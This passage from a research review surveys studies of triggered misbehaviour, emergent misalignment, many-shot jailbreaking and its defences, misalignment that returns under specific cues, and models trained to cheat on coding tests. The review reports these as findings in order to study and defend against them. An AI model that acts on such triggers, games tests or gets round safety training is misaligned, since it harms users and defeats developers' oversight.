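A triggered behaviour can also come from a small amount of later training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. The model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Without the 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1%. Someone who saw only the final model could easily conclude that rudeness had brought out a spiteful character from pretraining.

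The assistant absorbed traits mainly from characters who resembled it. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the assistant picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' about 10%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed this. The pattern largely held for a base model, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, when sample dialogues in the prompt set the character. However, the transfer was much weaker when the training data also contained pretraining-like text.

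These results are hard to explain with the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues. A story about a human adviser is not evidence about who the Assistant is, and no familiar character from pretraining mentions bees whenever someone says "don't". The researchers propose instead that the language model learns what follows a certain kind of internal state, and that a helpful character in a story and a helpful assistant in a chat put the language model in similar states.

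But the same process could operate during pretraining, because the data contains many stories about knowledgeable, polite people with hidden faults. In preliminary experiments, stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than stories about humans. If this holds at scale, removing text about AI, as Tice and colleagues did, would leave most of the influential characters in the data. *Story Imprinting* therefore offers both a rival explanation for any single triggered behaviour and a way pretraining could have caused it.

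### Damage to the cast of characters

Much of the evidence for stored personas comes from emergent misalignment. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Each model then answered a 30-item moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people, ten times per item.

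After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 73% of the time, up from 19% before fine-tuning; after fine-tuning on secure code, it did so 48% of the time. The measure of consistency across repeated answers by the same character fell by 75% on average after insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after secure code, so most of this instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The models showed no clear loss of general knowledge.

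For one of the models, Qwen3 235B, Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions the activations for 1,000 characters varied along. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the effective number of directions is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Four directions with equal variance give a value of 4. If one has a variance of 3.4 and the others 0.2 each, the value is about 1.4. After training on insecure code, the value in the last layer was 10.5% lower than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference between insecure and secure code was only half a percentage point.

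If every character shifted towards the same villain, this number would not change, so selection of a darker persona cannot be the full explanation. The questionnaire results also support this. Models playing an openly toxic character rated care and fairness low, whereas most of the misaligned models, answering as themselves, rated both highly. Costa and Vicente accept that damage and selection can occur together, and the strong effects of steering single features suggest that selection is part of the explanation.

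The possibility of such damage weakens the inference from emergent misalignment to a villainous persona learned in pretraining. But damage of this kind requires a change in the weights, and a prompt does not change them, so it cannot explain why an unmodified model changes character when its prompt contains a few facts.

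## Can the behaviour be removed, or only made harder to reach?

When a model learns an undesirable behaviour in pretraining, developers rarely repeat the pretraining. Instead, they train the model further and hope the behaviour goes away. The further training could erase the behaviour, so that no prompt could bring it back, or it could suppress the behaviour, leaving it in the weights but making it less likely to appear.

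If training only suppresses a behaviour, it lowers the log-odds of that behaviour before the prompt contains any bad examples. If each bad example still raises the log-odds as much as it did before training, the model needs more examples to reach the same probability, but a long enough prompt still elicits the behaviour. If training erases the behaviour, adding examples should not make it more likely. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that long prompts still elicited the unsafe behaviours, which favours suppression.

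The test can be wrong in both directions. A model could learn to disregard bad examples while keeping the behaviour they demonstrate, which would also produce a flat curve. Or it could lose a behaviour as simple as insulting people, then learn it again from the prompt. Researchers therefore also check how fast a behaviour returns under renewed training, whether particular cues revive it, and which weights it depends on.

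### Training against many demonstrations

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, measured the curves before and after two defences. For the first, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were long prompts in which a fake assistant insulted the user or answered harmful questions, followed by a proper final answer. The model learned only from that answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number sequences, included to protect the model's other abilities.

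The second defence, input cleaning, changes the prompt. Chat models rely on special markers to distinguish between speakers, and a company that hosts a model can strip these markers from user input. The bad examples remain in the prompt, but they no longer have the format of the assistant's earlier turns.

Ackerman and Panickssery recorded the model's loss on a bad answer after up to 48 examples and fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales. A high intercept means the bad answer starts out unlikely, and a negative slope means it becomes more likely with more examples. Suppression should therefore raise the intercept and leave the slope unchanged. Anil and colleagues had reported this pattern in their original work on many-shot jailbreaking.

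In the new results, by contrast, fine-tuning left the intercept for insults with cleaned input at 0.37 but changed the slope from −0.013 to +0.005, so further examples no longer helped the attack. For one set of harmful questions, also with cleaned input, the curve was only delayed. The intercept rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and the slope flattened from −0.022 to −0.013 but stayed negative. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work on these questions at around 256 examples, which would need about four times the fine-tuned model's context window.

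The table gives the share of answers that one of two AI judges considered appropriate after the longest prompts (28 examples for the third set of questions and 48 for the others).

| Test | No defence | Cleaning | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
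| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

The fine-tuning did not use the second or third sets, so the defence generalised to new questions of a similar kind. Cleaning alone worked well for harmful questions but poorly for insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model could not fully parse the altered format, so cleaning may work less well in larger models.

Their slope changed, although the earlier one had not, and they attribute this to the wider range of prompt formats in their training data. A changed slope means that fine-tuning did more than lower the prior. It probably did not erase anything, because the training was short and gentle and taught the model what to do after reading bad examples. The simplest explanation is that the model learned to treat such examples as a poor guide to its own next answer. Chen and colleagues kept harmful answers rare at every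 prompt length they tested by adding a single refusal to the prompt, without changing the weights, so a flat curve does not require erasure.

### How quickly training brings it back

Training the model on the behaviour again is a stricter test of whether it was removed. The model should relearn a suppressed behaviour faster than one it has lost and must learn from scratch.

In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) made two versions of each of three Qwen1.5 models. They gave one version safety training on 1,000 prompts with safe answers. They trained the other on harmful answers to the same prompts, then gave it the same safety training. Both versions then complied with fewer than 0.5% of 320 harmful requests, so their refusal rates did not show which one had learned harmful answers. Yang and colleagues then trained both versions on harmful answers. The table shows how often each version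 complied after 200 of these examples.

| Model size | Safety training only | Harmful training first | Gap, adjusted for starting rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 18.5% | 25.4% | 6.7 points |
| 4 billion | 32.9% | 44.8% | 12.1 points |
| 7 billion | 43.3% | 47.3% | 4.1 points |

The earlier exposure evidently had a lasting effect on the two smaller models. In the largest, the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it had disappeared by 800 examples. Yang and colleagues also translated the models' internal states during refusals into lists of 20 words. The lists from models with a harmful history contained more words for harmful goals or methods, but only about one extra word per ten lists.

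The experimenters added the harmful exposure by fine-tuning, so these gaps don't come from pretraining. The gaps also reflect how easily further training makes a model harmful, which may differ from how easily prompts do. Training the second version on 1,000 harmless answers first would test whether any extra training has the same effect. The versions without added exposure also became harmful quickly, perhaps because of what they had learned in pretraining, or perhaps because harmful compliance is easy to learn.

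Traces of harmless training can also outlast the behaviour it produced. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers trained a model on positive film reviews, then trained it back until its measured behaviour matched the starting point. The retrained model still assigned the original reviews a higher probability than the untouched model did, by about 13% per token after the longest initial training.

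Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to revert towards their pretraining behaviour in particular. According to the summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the pretraining corpus influences a model's behaviour more than the alignment data does because it is so much larger, and more deeply aligned models revert faster when something disturbs them. The film-review result is compatible with this theory, but elasticity alone cannot explain why traces of the later training survive. Reversion is also not inevitable. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents kept their safety gains through a second stage of training that rewarded only helpfulness.

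How developers suppress a behaviour also affects how long the suppression lasts. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers reduced this to 3.8%, but the rate rose to 14.8% after training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code. A new method, PEARL, reduced the misalignment rate to 1.0% and kept it below 2% throughout the same retraining.

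PEARL is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model often starts partway through a bad answer saved from its misaligned version and is rewarded for finishing well. This gives it practice at recovering, and Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not apply to a model that reliably recovers. However, He and colleagues tested PEARL against retraining, not against long prompts full of bad examples. When a smaller model had learned to cheat only after a specific cue, ordinary fine-tuning withstood heavy retraining better than PEARL did.

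### Behaviour that returns with the right cue

Standard tests can miss a behaviour that survives in a narrower set of contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found this after three common fixes for emergent misalignment (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026). All the bad behaviour in their experiments came from fine-tuning, not from pretraining alone.

The first fix is to dilute the bad training data with good data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the usual questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the system prompt asked for answers laid out like code, models trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

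Training on good data afterwards worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the code-like format. This was about ten times the rate without the format but still close to zero, so it seems harsh to call the fix a failure.

The third fix, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt during training that accounts for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with the biographical facts about Hitler. Most of the resulting models almost never gave Hitler's name without a system prompt, but they gave it nearly every time when the training prompt was restored. Even an instruction *never* to adopt an unexpected character could elicit the persona, perhaps because it shared so many words with the training prompt.

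In earlier work, models trained to write insecure code for users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, had seemed free of broad misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question had a similar classroom framing. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

Behaviours learned in pretraining might survive post-training in the same way, in contexts that resemble the text where the model learned them. Those contexts would be harder to find, because nobody has a list of cues to try for a web-scale corpus. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they knew the fine-tuning data.

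How far does training in one context reach? Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, propose that a default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, alongside local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training that changes the default should spread widely, while training that changes a local persona should stay local. They taught two small models four habits, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests, under each of 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they calculated

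$$\text{narrowness} = \text{rate under the training prompt} - \text{average rate under other prompts}.$$

Before the fine-tuning, they had measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The further a prompt moved them, the more narrowly the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama 3.1 8B. In a follow-up, they first taught a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default, then taught it to cheat under that prompt. The cheating spread completely, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1.

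If the same holds for safety training, which mostly takes place in contexts close to the default, its effects should extend well beyond those contexts but be weakest far from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues found that harmful answers became more common with distance from the Assistant, which fits this prediction. The prediction is still an extrapolation, because Zhao and colleagues added new habits rather than suppressing old ones. They also varied only the system prompt, so the results might differ for a context that builds up over a conversation or comes from a document.

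Zhao and colleagues turned the idea into a training method that penalises a model for changing its default answers while it learns under another prompt. In reinforcement learning on coding problems, this cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2% and kept most of the gain in accuracy. When they instead used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen3-4B to cheat directly, the method cut cheating under other prompts from 69.5% to 10.7%. The model still cheated 74.2% of the time under the training prompt, so a developer who tested only the other prompts would underestimate how much it could cheat.

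### What post-training changes in the weights

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that harmful answers depend on. They used gradients to estimate how much less probable a harmful answer would become if a given weight were set to zero. They then zeroed the weights that mattered most for harmful answers, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

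In three post-trained models, zeroing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even in tests that bypassed the models' refusals. Weights the researchers had identified from malware requests also affected hate speech and other kinds of harm. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful.

This separation was much weaker in base models, where reducing harmful answers did more damage to general ability. In OLMo 3 7B, it developed gradually and became clearest from preference optimisation onwards. Post-training therefore seems to reorganise how a model produces harmful text as well as teaching it to refuse. Zeroing the weights for harmful answers did not fully erase the ability to produce them, since fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored it. Emergent misalignment depended on a different small set of weights.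 Zeroing those weights before the harmful fine-tuning reduced the misalignment, but zeroing the weights for harmful answers did not, so removing one kind of misbehaviour may leave another in place.

Later training can hide good behaviour in the same way. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) argues that training models to reason can mask their safety mechanisms without removing them, and that developers can reactivate those mechanisms. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that models may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it.

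### What removal would cost

Ackerman and Panickssery's results suggest that a model can be protected from bad examples without losing much of its useful ability to follow good ones, a loss Millière feared. Their fine-tuned model learned a new labelling task from up to 64 examples as well as the original did, and refused fewer harmless requests. In long, friendly conversations, however, AI judges preferred the original's answers by more than two to one, apparently because the fine-tuned model explained less. The side effects were clearer in the models altered by Orgad and colleagues, which followed instructions less well and refused too often.

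Knowledge of misconduct is also useful. A model that has never read abuse may not recognise it, which would make it a poor moderator. In an early experiment, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models pretrained on heavily filtered text generated the least toxic text but were also the worst at identifying it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that adding text from the forum 4chan to the pretraining data made base models more toxic. Once researchers steered the models' activations away from toxicity, however, those trained with the 4chan text were *less* toxic than those trained without it. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that extra stories about badly behaved AIs left the post-trained model less misaligned.

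Removing harmful text from the pretraining data may not remove the ability to give harmful answers. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world of drugs and their effects and pretrained small models on descriptions of it. The only harmful texts were those that started from a bad outcome and named a drug that causes it. Models pretrained without these texts could still work out the answers, because they had read about the drugs' side effects and had learned from safe examples to reason backwards from an outcome to a drug. After safety training, these models gave harmful answers in 30.6% of cases under an attack on the prompt and in 43.2% after harmless fine-tuning.

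Deleting every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. The best compromise kept the side effects in the data and added a short verdict, safe or unsafe, after each passage, so that the model learned to judge text while generating it. This gave rates of 7.6% and 2.2%, with an accuracy of 75.0%.
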